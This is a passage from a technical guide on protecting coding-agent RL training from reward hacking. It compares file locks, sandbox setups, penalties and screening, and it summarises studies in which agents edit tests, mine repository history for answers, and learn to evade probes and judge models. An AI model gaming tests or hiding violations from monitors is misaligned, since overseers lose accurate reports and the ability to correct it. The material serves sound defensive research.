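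Zabounidis and colleagues also trained masked agents to predict which actions the mask would allow, alongside playing the game. In Craftax, agents given the best version of this training scored 43.2 when they used their own predictions in place of the real mask, while agents trained with the mask alone fell to −0.9. This isn't directly comparable to the smaller drop Huang and Ontañón found, because their test removed the mask instead of replacing it with predictions. The result does suggest that an agent needs some reason during training to learn where the limits are. A comparable exercise for a coding agent would be to have it list the files it may change before it starts, and to check the list against the labels.

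### When the block comes off

Researchers studied blocking actions in reinforcement learning before they used it to train coding agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that checks each action against a formal safety rule. One version masks unsafe actions by giving the agent a list of safe ones. Another lets the agent choose first, then substitutes a safe action if the choice would break the rule.

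When the shield replaces an unsafe action, training still has to treat the agent's original choice in some way, as it does with a file lock. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. If the agent receives whatever reward the substitute earns, an unsafe choice can become part of its best policy, because the shield always turns it into something safe. This is close to a visible lock with no penalty for attempts. If the agent is punished for the unsafe choice instead, it can learn to avoid that choice without ever carrying it out, as with a lock that penalizes attempts, but the final policy isn't guaranteed to be free of unsafe choices. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, and they don't remove it in any of their experiments.

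Their experiments also show that punishing blocked choices can lead an agent to learn a worse route. In one of two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls or another robot, only an agent that ranked three actions at a time and received no punishment found the best route.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing what happens without the block. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocked every move that would cause a "catastrophe", and penalized the agent for each attempt. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then did the blocking for the rest of the training.

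The comparison agents had the same human protection at the start but lost it afterwards. They still got a large penalty for each catastrophe, and in Pong the penalty was more than they could gain in a whole game. They learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate levelled off above zero in all three games.

Saunders and colleagues traced the remaining catastrophes in Pong to forgetting. In agents that still had the block, they counted the moves it stopped. After an agent had mastered the game, it still attempted about 12 catastrophes in every 1,000 episodes. Making it always choose its most likely action didn't help while it was still learning. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 3 in 1,000 when the agent chose its actions with some randomness, and to zero when it always chose the most likely one. During continued training, the probability of a catastrophic move swung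 between one in a billion and 30%. Once the agent learned to avoid the move, it stopped receiving the penalty, and it gradually forgot to avoid the move as it went on training on everything else.

This is better evidence about penalties than about locks, because the agents without the block were still penalized for catastrophes. An agent that lost both would have had even less incentive to avoid catastrophes. The study also used small networks that learned each game from scratch, and a language model may forget less easily.

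In their third game, Road Runner, the agent learned to get around the block. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level and collect more points. An early version of the classifier stopped the usual way of doing this. After about 16 million frames, the agent found another way by waiting in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier apparently didn't recognize the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests would have the same incentive to find a gap in a lock or a detector.

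### When violations become rare

A penalty changes the reward only when a rollout contains a violation. If a fraction q of all rollouts contains a violation, and rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one such rollout is 1 − (1 − q)⁸.

| Rollouts with a violation | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

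Real violations probably cluster in the few tasks that tempt the agent, so even fewer groups would contain one. When a single rollout does commit a violation, the penalty strongly discourages it. In a group with seven honest passes and one edit scored at −1, the edit has an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. The penalty therefore puts no pressure on the agent for long stretches of training and occasionally produces a large correction.

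The same thing happened in Pong. Saunders and colleagues at first saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, but only about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. When catastrophes are that rare, it is harder to train the classifier. A person took about four hours to collect the 120 examples it needed. They estimate that this would have taken 110 days with an agent that avoided catastrophes from the beginning. A designer who needs real violations to test a detector should therefore save the ones from early training.

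A low violation rate doesn't show why the agent leaves protected files alone. The agent may have learned to respect signs that a file is protected, or it may have become good enough at the training tasks that changing a test no longer helps. In the second case, a harder task could bring the edits back.

Lassoued and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary mask and adding the total probability of all invalid actions to the training loss. This lowers the probability of an invalid action even if the agent never picks it, but the effect weakens as that probability falls. The method would be hard to apply to a coding agent because countless commands can change a file, and there is no practical way to add up their probabilities.

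If no rollout in a group edits a protected file, an ordinary penalty produces the same update whether it is set at 0, 1 or 100 points. Any further learning about protected files then has to come from tasks where some rollouts still edit them, or from a reward for something other than avoiding violations.

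## Making protected files unwritable

A lock protects the reward throughout training, whereas a penalty affects training only while some rollouts still contain violations. However, a lock doesn't necessarily teach the agent not to try editing protected files. Changing file permissions isn't enough to protect the reward, because an agent can also affect its grade through installed packages, background processes and files that didn't exist when the task began.

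### Securing the reward in six steps

| Step | Failure it removes | What the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the grading tests until the agent has finished | The agent edits those tests, or writes code to fit their exact inputs | Nothing, though it has less to go on |
| Run the agent without write access to protected files | The agent changes a visible test and relies on the false pass | An error when it tries to write |
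| Export only the changes to permitted files | Altered packages or settings reach the grader | Nothing |
| Apply those changes in a fresh container | Background processes or altered tools affect the tests | Nothing |
| Restore the protected files | Code that runs during the build changes a test | Nothing |
| Check the files and the list of tests that ran | The restoration fails, or some tests never run | Nothing |

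In the pagination task, the designer can remove `test_partial_page` from the agent's copy of the repository and leave `test_full_pages`, so the agent can't change the 3 to a 2. Du and colleagues keep the grading tests, the lists of relevant test names and the original fix in a separate folder that they upload only after the agent has finished. The drawback is that the issue then has to describe everything the tests check. If it asks for the page count in the website's API without naming the field, an agent that calls it `pages` will fail a hidden test that checks for `page_count`.

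The other tests stay in the repository because the agent needs to read and run them. The agent should work under a user account that can't write to them. It shouldn't use the Linux administrator account, the default in many containers, because that account ignores ordinary write permissions. On Linux, permission to delete or rename a file also depends on its folder, so an agent that can write to the `tests` folder can delete a read-only test and create a new file with the same name.

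Locking the whole folder would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from adding the new test files that the pagination task allows. Read-only mounts, which make outside files readable but not writable inside a container, can protect the existing tests individually. Du and colleagues mount their grading tools and the agent's own software this way.

Without this lock, the later steps would produce the same reward, but the agent's own test runs would be misleading. If the agent can see and edit `test_partial_page`, it can make both tests pass and may stop while the last page is still missing. With the lock, the test keeps failing, so the agent has a reason to continue. The error message should state the rule, because the agents in Lim and Neo's experiment usually tried to get around a bare read-only error.

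When the agent stops, the grader takes over:

```
in the agent's container:
    stop all of the agent's processes
    compare the repository with a stored copy of its starting state
    patch = changes to files on the may_change and may_create lists
    save all other changes in a log

in a fresh container made from the same image:
    apply the patch
    run `make client` and compile anything else the tests need
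    put back the original reward-deciding files
    delete any new file that could affect the tests, such as conftest.py
    add the withheld tests
    compare every reward-deciding file with its stored fingerprint
    run the tests and compare the results with the list of expected tests
```

Plain `git diff` is a poor way to export the patch. It leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking, and it shows nothing if the agent has committed its work, so a correct solution can fail. Comparing the repository with a stored copy avoids both problems.

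A fresh container discards everything outside the patch and adds little time. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, setting up a sandbox took 21.6 seconds of an average 920-second attempt, so a second sandbox would add about 2%. However, the grader has to rebuild whatever the tests run. This matters most in languages such as TypeScript, where tests may use compiled output and can pass or fail because of an old build. The grader restores the protected files after the build because building a project can run code the agent wrote.

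A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. Matching fingerprints show that the right tests are in place but not that they ran. A test program that ends early and reports success would count as a pass if the grader didn't look for each expected test by name.

Fingerprints also miss changes in a program's memory. *Steering RL Training* describes a coding environment that defines its tests before it runs the model's code, which lets the model's code replace the function that runs the tests. Every file on disk would still match its fingerprint. A designer can prevent this by running the submitted code in one process and checking its output in another that the code can't access.

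### What agents did before teams added defences

Du and colleagues report how often four problems occurred before they added their defences:

| Problem | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works |
| The agent edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and revert edits to them |
| The agent downloaded the published fix | 1.9% | Block the network with a firewall the agent can't change |
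| The grader applied the original fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

Only the last figure has a stated denominator, the number of tasks the researchers inspected. For the other three, Du and colleagues don't say whether they counted rollouts or tasks, or whether the ranges cover different agents, training runs or stages of training. The most natural reading is shares of rollouts, since each figure describes something an agent does during a rollout. If so, and if rollouts were independent, between 18% and 82% of groups of eight rollouts would contain an edit to a test file. Some of those edits may have been honest additions, though, so 19.4% isn't a measured rate of cheating.

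The repository history matters because it can contain the answer. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents looked for the answer across 5,174 runs on a benchmark that asks them to restore a feature removed from a repository. The prompt forbade agents to retrieve the original code, but they had access to the repository history and the internet. A rule-based search flagged about a quarter of the runs, and a language model read those to decide whether the agent had obtained the code.

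Agents had done so in 16% of all runs, and in up to 40% for one model, mostly by searching the history. An instruction in the prompt didn't prevent it. These were benchmark runs, so no reward was reinforcing the behaviour, and training could make it more common.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour during training but gives no rates. The agents searched the repository's history for the original fix and fetched source code with download commands, the Python package manager and Python's networking tools. Making the test files unwritable prevents none of this, so the sandbox also has to block the agent's access to the solution.

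### How the published defences differ

Wang and colleagues first tried hiding only the commits that contained the original code. Agents kept exploiting the rest of the history, because a feature usually develops over many commits. The researchers then removed the history and supplied each repository as a single commit. Du and colleagues do the same while the agent works, but restore the history if grading needs it, as it might for a project that calculates its version number from past releases.

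He and colleagues disable Git commands and hide the folder that stores the history. A single commit seems better, since the agent can still use Git to review its own changes, as it would in an ordinary repository.

The teams also block the internet in different ways. Wang and colleagues filter commands such as `git clone` and package downloads, so their protection depends on listing the right commands. He and colleagues allow connections only to approved services, which also blocks a short Python program that tries to download a file from anywhere else. Du and colleagues run their firewall in a separate container with privileges the agent doesn't have.

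*Why harness-native training*, the description Lego-X published with its model, adds that the network comes back on for grading. A designer who turns it back on should allow only the connections the tests need, because the agent's code also runs during grading.

Wang and colleagues discard any edits to files that the tests use, then grade the solution in a fresh container. Du and colleagues upload the tests to the sandbox where the agent worked. He and colleagues describe two safeguards against reward hacking, restrictions on Git and on the network, but neither protects test files. Zhao and colleagues grade a patch, and record invalid patches, timeouts and broken environments separately so that they don't mistake a faulty setup for a hard type of task.

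The benchmark by Zou and colleagues gives the agent less freedom. The agent describes a change, and an editor shared by all the agents in the study makes it. If a step breaks one of the task's constraints, the benchmark counts it as invalid and shows the agent a flag next to the score. A shared editor gives the designer a single place to enforce a list of editable files. It suits experiments in which an agent proposes one change at a time, but an ordinary coding agent also runs commands, many of which change files without going through the editor.

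### The case for a lock

When the tests are locked, the grader uses its own copy, so editing them earns the agent no reward, even if a detector might have missed the edit. Grading doesn't require judging the agent's intent, and the designer doesn't have to decide how large the penalty for a violation should be. An agent that adds a permitted test also can't lose reward because a detector wrongly flagged it.

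A visible lock also keeps the agent from practicing successful violations, because no rollout contains an edited test as long as the lock holds. Restoring the file at grading doesn't have this advantage, since the edit succeeds in the agent's sandbox.

It is less clear how much these defences improve training. Du and colleagues' agent improved from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, and He and colleagues' smaller model improved from 41.8% to 56.4%. Agents can evidently learn a lot with such defences in place, but these gains don't show how much the defences contributed.

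### What a lock costs

Locking a whole file makes some tasks impossible. In the pagination repository, `pyproject.toml` holds both the test settings and the project's dependencies. If the file is locked and a fix needs a new dependency, every rollout fails and the agent learns nothing from the group. Letting the agent edit the file and restoring only the test settings at grading works better.

A task broken in this way is hard to tell from a difficult one. Du and colleagues had a separate model try each candidate task four times, and kept the tasks it solved between one and three times. The model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks in the unscreened pool. Screening removes tasks that a lock has made impossible, but it doesn't show why the model failed them, and the training set can lose tasks in which changing a protected file is the right thing to do.

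He and colleagues also ran a model four times on each task, but added 1,000 tasks it had failed every time so that the set wouldn't be too easy. Selecting tasks this way can keep broken ones in training.

A mistaken lock can also make correct solutions fail. Suppose all eight agents fix the page count correctly, but two of them move the calculation to a new file, `src/paging.py`. The designer's `may_create` list allows only new test files, so the grader leaves `src/paging.py` out of the patch and the tests fail. Those two rollouts score 0 and the other six score 1, which gives advantages of −1.73 for the two and +0.58 for the six. The update then discourages the agent from creating source files.

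Restrictions on the sandbox can break the grader. *Rewards and throughput*, a documentation page for a training system, describes a run in which every reward was 0 even though the agent's own tests appeared to pass. The grader needed to download code from GitHub, but the sandbox couldn't connect to it. The software logged only a warning, and the grader recorded a 0. Nothing crashed, so the run could have continued for hours without the agent learning anything. The solution was to keep a copy of the code on shared storage and mount it read-only in every sandbox.

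When only some rollouts fail this way, the agent can seem to be getting worse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average score on their validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader, and the cause was the task setup. In their main runs, they excluded attempts that ended in an infrastructure failure from the advantage calculation, which removed 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent software. Excluding infrastructure failures wouldn't help the two agents that created `src/paging.py`, because their failures look like ordinary test failures.

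A lock also blocks only the routes its designer thought of. Wang and colleagues built each container image with the finished code in place, then rolled back only the source files. They found copies of the answer among installed packages, in package caches and in compiled files. Some agents found a copy in the Python installation that the agents' own software used.

An agent can also still hard-code answers for the examples it sees, although withholding the test makes `if items == 41: return 3` unlikely. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to their ability to detect reward hacking, while a judging model was highly effective in clear cases. A designer worried about special cases should therefore have a person or a model read the patches.

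### Checking that a lock works

The most useful check is to run the reference solution, usually the original programmers' fix, through the whole pipeline. The reviewer removes its changes to the tests, applies the rest in the agent's container as the agent's user, and has the grader process it like any other submission. Applying the fix directly in the grading container would skip the export step, where files are most likely to go missing.

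One run isn't enough, because some tests give different results on identical code. Wang and colleagues graded 3,190 attempts twice, and in 351 of them the repository's ordinary tests failed in one grading but not the other.

Tests that accept the reference solution can still reject other correct solutions. Wang and colleagues examined security tests that project maintainers had written alongside their own fixes. These tests rejected 16.7% of 635 secure solutions, mostly because the tests required some detail of the original fix. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, they rejected every secure solution.

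The reviewer should also compare some recorded results with the raw test output. In the same study, 36 Python solutions were recorded as passing even though they had failed a security test, because the grading program misread the output or allowed a certain number of failures.

| Check | Result if the lock works |
|---|---|
| Run the reference solution through the whole pipeline several times | Reward 1 every time |
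| Submit no changes | Reward 0; a 1 may mean that the grader applies the fix itself |
| Submit a correct solution that differs from the reference and adds a source file | Reward 1 |
| Give the grader a patch that only changes a reward-deciding file, then one that only adds a `conftest.py` | Reward 0 both times |
| Give the grader the reference solution together with a changed test | Reward 1, with the original test in place |
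| Try to write to, delete and rename each protected file and its folder from the agent's account | An error that states the rule, and unchanged fingerprints |
| Search the agent's container for the fixed code, including packages, caches and history | No copies |
| Remove something the grader needs | An environment failure, with no reward recorded |

Wang and colleagues searched for copies by recreating the fixed version of each relevant file and comparing it with every file in the container image. After deleting a copy, they reran the tests on both the vulnerable and the fixed code, because the tests sometimes needed the deleted file. If they couldn't remove the answer without breaking the tests, they dropped the task.

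## Leaving files writable and penalizing violations

If protected files stay writable, the agent can learn not to edit them from what happens when it does. This takes more supervision than a lock. The designer has to detect violations, choose between penalizing and screening them, set the size of any penalty, and watch for signs that the agent is learning to make edits the detector misses.

The grader can still restore a file that was writable during the rollout, and the designer should combine restoration with the penalty where possible. Suppose an agent changes the 3 to a 2 in the pagination test and leaves the function broken. With restoration, it scores 0 if the detector misses the edit and −1 if the detector catches it, so the edit never raises its score. Without restoration, the broken function passes the test, and the agent is rewarded unless the detector catches the edit. The detector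 is also the only safeguard when restoring the file doesn't undo the benefit of the violation, for example because the submitted code replaces the testing function in memory.

### Detecting violations

The grader can also use its comparison of the repository with a stored copy to find most violations, after excluding authorized changes and any the agent made before seeing the rule. The comparison misses an agent that edits a test, runs it and then undoes the edit, but a log of file writes kept outside the agent's container would show the temporary change. Such edits are often harmless, since programmers add print statements to tests while debugging, so the designer should penalize them only if the written rule forbids temporary edits too.

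The benchmark by Gabor and colleagues shows what a file comparison can and can't find. They used three detectors on the same coding agents and had a person review 27 suspicious cases. One detector looked for edits to the test files. Another ran tests hidden from the agent, up to 30% of each problem's original tests. The third was a language model that read the problem statement and the agent's final solution, then judged whether the solution was honest.

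| Detector | What it found | Its errors |
|---|---|---|
| File-edit detection | One rewritten test script and five deletions of test files | It can't find hard-coded answers, which are in the solution file |
| Held-out tests | Seven reward hacks and three partial solutions that only fit the visible tests | It also flagged four honest solutions, and it passed three partial ones |
| GPT-5 as the judge | Every known hack on problems with clear tests | One false alarm on those problems; two false alarms and two misses on problems with faulty or overly strict tests |

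The judge's results cover 308 solutions, only about a dozen of them hacks, which is too few to rank the better judges reliably. Nobody checked every unflagged solution, so the judge may have missed more hacks than were counted.

The judge never received the test files, so it could not detect changes to them. A file comparison can detect those changes but not hard-coded answers, so a designer who wants to penalize both needs both detectors.

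The rewritten test script also shows why the detector should check for the edit itself. After a failed test run, Gemini CLI changed how the script handled input and output and removed its time limit. Its solution passed the original script too, and held-out tests found no problem with it, even though the agent had changed a file used to grade its work.

Judges probably do worse in real repositories than on these short contest problems. Gabor and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues found judges much less reliable on repository tasks. Gabor's team also compares its results with those of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. GPT-5 missed 16.7% of hacks in both studies, but its false-alarm rate was 1% on the contest problems and 4.6% on METR's more complex tasks.

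### The break-even detection rate

A detector can miss some violations and still make them unprofitable. Suppose that the grader runs the edited tests, so an undetected violation earns 1, and that a detected one earns −L. An honest attempt earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If the detector catches a fraction d of violations, a violation earns on average

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−L) = 1 − d(1 + L)

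An honest attempt earns q on average. Violating therefore pays as long as 1 − d(1 + L) is greater than q, or

d < (1 − q) / (1 + L)

The table gives the detection rate at which violating stops paying.

| Score of a detected violation | Honest success rate 30% | Honest success rate 5% | Task the agent can't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, like an honest failure (L = 0) | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| −1 (L = 1) | 35% | 47.5% | 50% |
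| −3 (L = 3) | 17.5% | 23.8% | 25% |

Hard tasks need better detection because honest work earns less reward on them. Reflection gives detected hacks zero reward, which corresponds to the first row. An agent that can't solve a task would get zero anyway, so violating raises its expected reward if the detector misses even a few violations.

False alarms raise the required rate. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of honest rollouts and the designer subtracts the same 1 + L from their scores, an honest attempt earns only q − f(1 + L). Violating then pays while

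d − f < (1 − q) / (1 + L)

The important quantity is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With L = 1, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the 35% in the table to 40% and the 47.5% to 52.5%.

The same formula gives a minimum penalty. If a detector catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts, L has to exceed 0.9 on a task with a 5% success rate. If it catches only 30%, L has to exceed 3.75, large enough to weaken the signal for fixing bugs and encourage inaction. A larger penalty therefore can't easily make up for a poor detector. A file comparison with correct labels catches nearly everything it looks for, so a detected violation can score −0.5 or −1.

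These figures should come from the hardest tasks in the training set. An average success rate of 30% may combine tasks the agent nearly always solves with others it never solves, and violations will increase the agent's expected reward on the unsolved tasks first. The formula also assumes that the agent already makes the edit sometimes, so it predicts whether training will reinforce the edit, not when the agent will first try it.

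### Penalizing or screening

Screening drops a flagged rollout from the batch, so the rollout doesn't count towards the group's mean and its actions are neither reinforced nor discouraged. False alarms do less damage this way than under a penalty, because a wrongly flagged solution is only wasted, not discouraged.

Undetected violations are a bigger problem under screening. Suppose that, in the pagination group with three honest passes, three honest failures and two test edits, the grader runs the edited tests and the detector catches only one edit.

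| Rollout | Advantage with screening | Advantage with a penalty (caught edit scored at −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught edit | None | −1.98 |
| Missed edit | +0.87 | +0.90 |
| Honest pass | +0.87 | +0.90 |
| Honest failure | −1.15 | −0.54 |

With a penalty, the two edits have an average advantage of −0.54, so the update discourages editing overall. With screening, only the edit that worked affects the update. A better detector makes such edits rarer, but training still reinforces editing as long as some escape detection and score above average.

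### The overwrite-tests experiment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties and screening in a setting where a model could replace its own tests. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. The model wrote one answer per problem, without tools or written reasoning. It earned 3 points for code that passed all the tests and 0.5 for code in a valid format.

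The researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its answer, but not that defining a function with that name would replace the grader's version. They counted an answer as a reward hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. If an answer replaced the tests but also solved the problem, they recorded it separately as a correct answer with an attempted hack.

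The experiment had two rounds. The first, in 2025, used three training runs per condition, each with a different random seed, which mainly changed the order of the problems. The second used ten runs per condition, twice as many training steps and different detectors.

In the first round, the untrained model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without any intervention, the model discovered the hack in every training run within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it hacked on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it gave a correct answer but replaced the tests anyway. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, and others printed results without checking them or tested only the examples from the problem statement. The researchers varied the function's name during evaluation, so the model hadn't just memorized `run_tests`.

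The baseline with the loophole closed is the closest this experiment comes to training with locked test files. The model trained on the same problems but couldn't replace the tests. When the researchers then evaluated it with the loophole open, it hacked in roughly 0% of its answers.

This shows that training without the loophole didn't create a tendency to hack, but not that it taught restraint, because the untrained model hardly ever hacked either. The baseline's training prompts didn't mention the evaluation function, so the model had little reason to try replacing it and never saw an error that would discourage it. A coding agent that already edits tests in 5% of its rollouts would be a better subject for this comparison. The experiment also didn't continue training the baseline with the loophole open. If it had, the baseline might well have learned the hack as quickly as the untrained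 model did.

**With exact labels**, hacking in the first round stayed at about 0% with the penalty and rose to only 0.9% with screening. The penalty was 3 points, so a detected hack scored the same as a wrong answer in a valid format. Both groups of models also solved more problems than the baseline with the loophole closed. The researchers didn't expect this and didn't establish its cause.

When labels were less accurate, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, but screening preserved more of the model's coding skill. To simulate weaker detectors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the correct labels at random. They also tried two real detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a judging model.

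Across these detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty. Models trained with more accurate detectors coded better under both methods, because fewer honest answers lost their reward or were dropped from the batch.

The only penalty run that failed used labels that were 90% accurate. A detected hack scored 0.5 and an undetected one 3.5, for an average of 0.8. A wrong answer usually scored 0.5, so on problems the model couldn't solve, hacking earned a higher score on average. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have lowered the average score for hacking to −0.1.

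Screening can also fail by removing too much. In one run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge, which was less accurate on long answers, began to flag nearly all of them. The few answers left in the batch were almost all hacks the judge had missed, and these determined the model's updates.

### Why the detectors did worse in the second round

In the second round, most runs with a penalty still learned to hack, whether the detector was a probe or a judge. These detectors had less information about the hack than those in the first round. The researchers had trained the first probe on examples of this loophole, but trained the new one on other kinds of dishonest behaviour. The first judge's instructions listed replacing the evaluation function as an example of cheating, while the new judge's instructions only described reward hacking in general terms.

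The break-even formula suggests that these penalties were too small from the start. Before training, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers, a gap of about 64 points. The probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6%, a gap of about 41 points. The penalty again made a detected hack score the same as a wrong answer, so L was 0. Since the model solved about 20% of the problems, the break-even gap was 80 points.

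Doubling the penalty lowers the requirement to 40 points, which both detectors met, though the probe only barely did. Halving the penalty leaves hacking worthwhile even with a perfect detector, because a model caught hacking still keeps half the reward for a correct answer. When Wong and colleagues varied the penalty, they likewise found that heavier penalties suppressed hacking more and light ones didn't suppress it at all.

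Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any detector, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on the standard problems, but in six of ten on an easier set, where it started with a 49% success rate. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. This fits the formula, because honest work yields more reward when the model can solve the problems.

**Screening with exact labels** also failed in four of the ten runs, even though it removed every reward hack from training. The definition of a hack excluded answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in the batch and earned full reward, so training reinforced replacing the tests, and hacking increased as this behavior became more common.

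With protected files, the detector should therefore flag every unauthorized edit, even if the agent also fixes the bug.

The kind of errors a detector makes can matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues again simulated detectors by flipping labels at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated detectors suppressed hacking and preserved coding skill at least as well as real detectors with the same or higher accuracy. The model learned to exploit the real detectors' consistent mistakes, but it can't learn to exploit random errors because nothing in an answer predicts them.

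The experiment used a single small model, and models differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and that GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new problems much more readily. The 80 to 100 steps in the first round are therefore a poor estimate of how quickly another model would find a loophole.

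### Training prompts that permit the hack

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that encourages or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction, so that it stops when the instruction is gone.

Wong and colleagues tried several such prompts in the first round. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. In another, they presented the task as a search for flaws in the training environment, and in others they explained the loophole outright. After the researchers removed the prompts, some models hacked rarely and others almost always. The most protective prompt combined the first instruction with an explanation of the loophole, but it also reduced coding skill the most.

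Anthropic studied a different benefit of permission in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

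Three kinds of mitigation worked against this wider misbehaviour:

- **Preventing the hacking** also prevented the behaviour that grew out of it. A penalty based on accurate labels was one way to do this.
- **More varied safety training** reduced the wider misbehaviour. Safety training on ordinary chats alone made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.
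- **Permission in the training prompt** did not stop the model from learning to hack, but it kept the hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour.

Permission probably changed the result because it meant the hack was no longer disobedient. When a model cheats against its developers' wishes, training can reinforce disobedience as well as the coding trick. If the prompt allows the trick, rewarding it is less likely to make the model disobey in other situations.

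This makes inoculation prompting useful when a designer suspects a loophole but can't find or close it. It is much less useful for teaching an agent to leave protected files alone, because the prompt authorizes test edits and the agent then practices making them. The designer would still have to check whether the agent stops when the permission is removed, and the results with Qwen3-4B suggest that this varies a great deal between runs.

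### Do penalties teach concealment?

Penalizing detected violations can also teach an agent to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues trace this concern to Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who used a model to read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) and penalized the reward hacking that the model detected. The agent could keep hacking despite the penalty and hide its intentions when writing its reasoning, which made it both dishonest and harder to monitor.

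Later studies extended the result to other detectors. Wong and colleagues report that Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasoning can become less revealing even when the detector reads only the final output. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models learned to evade probes when the probe's score made up most of the reward. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that training against a probe could produce either honesty or evasion.

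In the second round of the overwrite-tests experiment, the model learned to evade both probes and judges. It first settled on kinds of hack that the probe already tended to miss. Once hacking was common, the model's internal activity also changed, so the probe gave similar answers lower scores. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this, even though the model never received the probe's score directly.

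Hacks that got past the judge were more likely to come with text that made them look legitimate. In runs with the judge, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a detector. The share with printed test results with labels such as "Example 1" rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so neither explains the evasion on its own.

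The evasion also worked on judges that weren't used in training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used for the penalty and by 30 to 34% for three other judges. So a designer can't assume that a second language model will catch what the first one misses. Stronger judges held up better during training, but letting the judge reason before answering helped one model and hurt another.

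A file comparison is much harder to fool, because no comment or explanation can make two different files match. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* also supports direct checks, with a small experiment in which a model learned to copy a value from the prompt instead of solving the problem. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but so did a simple text search of the model's answers. When a program can check for a violation directly, a learned detector adds overhead and gives the agent more to exploit.

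The comparison still doesn't prevent every kind of evasion. An agent penalized for editing tests may start hard-coding answers, undoing its edits before the final check, or using a file the designer forgot to label. Drori and colleagues' result also applies here, since penalizing the edit might affect the agent's written reasoning even if the detector never reads that reasoning. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for the changes the comparison covers, and designers have to look separately for other kinds of evasion.

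### Watching for evasion during training

The designer can't tell from the number of flagged rollouts whether violations are becoming rarer or only harder to detect, so the result of at least one check must not affect the reward. This check could be a file comparison if a judge decides the penalty, or a person reading a sample of the patches that passed if a file comparison decides it.

| Sign during training | Likely explanation |
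|---|---|
| The detector and the independent check both find fewer violations | Violations are becoming rarer |
| The detector finds fewer violations, but the independent check doesn't | The agent is evading the detector |
| Test edits disappear while hard-coded answers increase | The agent has replaced one shortcut with another |
| Answers grow longer, with more explanations and claims that the tests passed | Training is reinforcing text that sways the judge |
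| A probe recognizes fewer violations from a saved set | The model's internal activity has changed |
| Penalties and correct solutions both drop towards zero | The agent avoids the penalty by not attempting the task |

A detector can become less useful even when the agent never hacks. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model never hacked, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers. By the end, the probe flagged almost none, and the share of real hacks it caught in a set of saved examples had fallen from 89% to 48%. Training had taught the model to avoid false alarms, but the same change would have hidden real hacks if they had appeared later.

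Screening avoided this internal change in the runs with probes, although models still learned hacks that the probe missed. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening with probes and setting the threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even if this causes more false alarms. Screening did not have this benefit with judges, and there they recommend using a stronger model.

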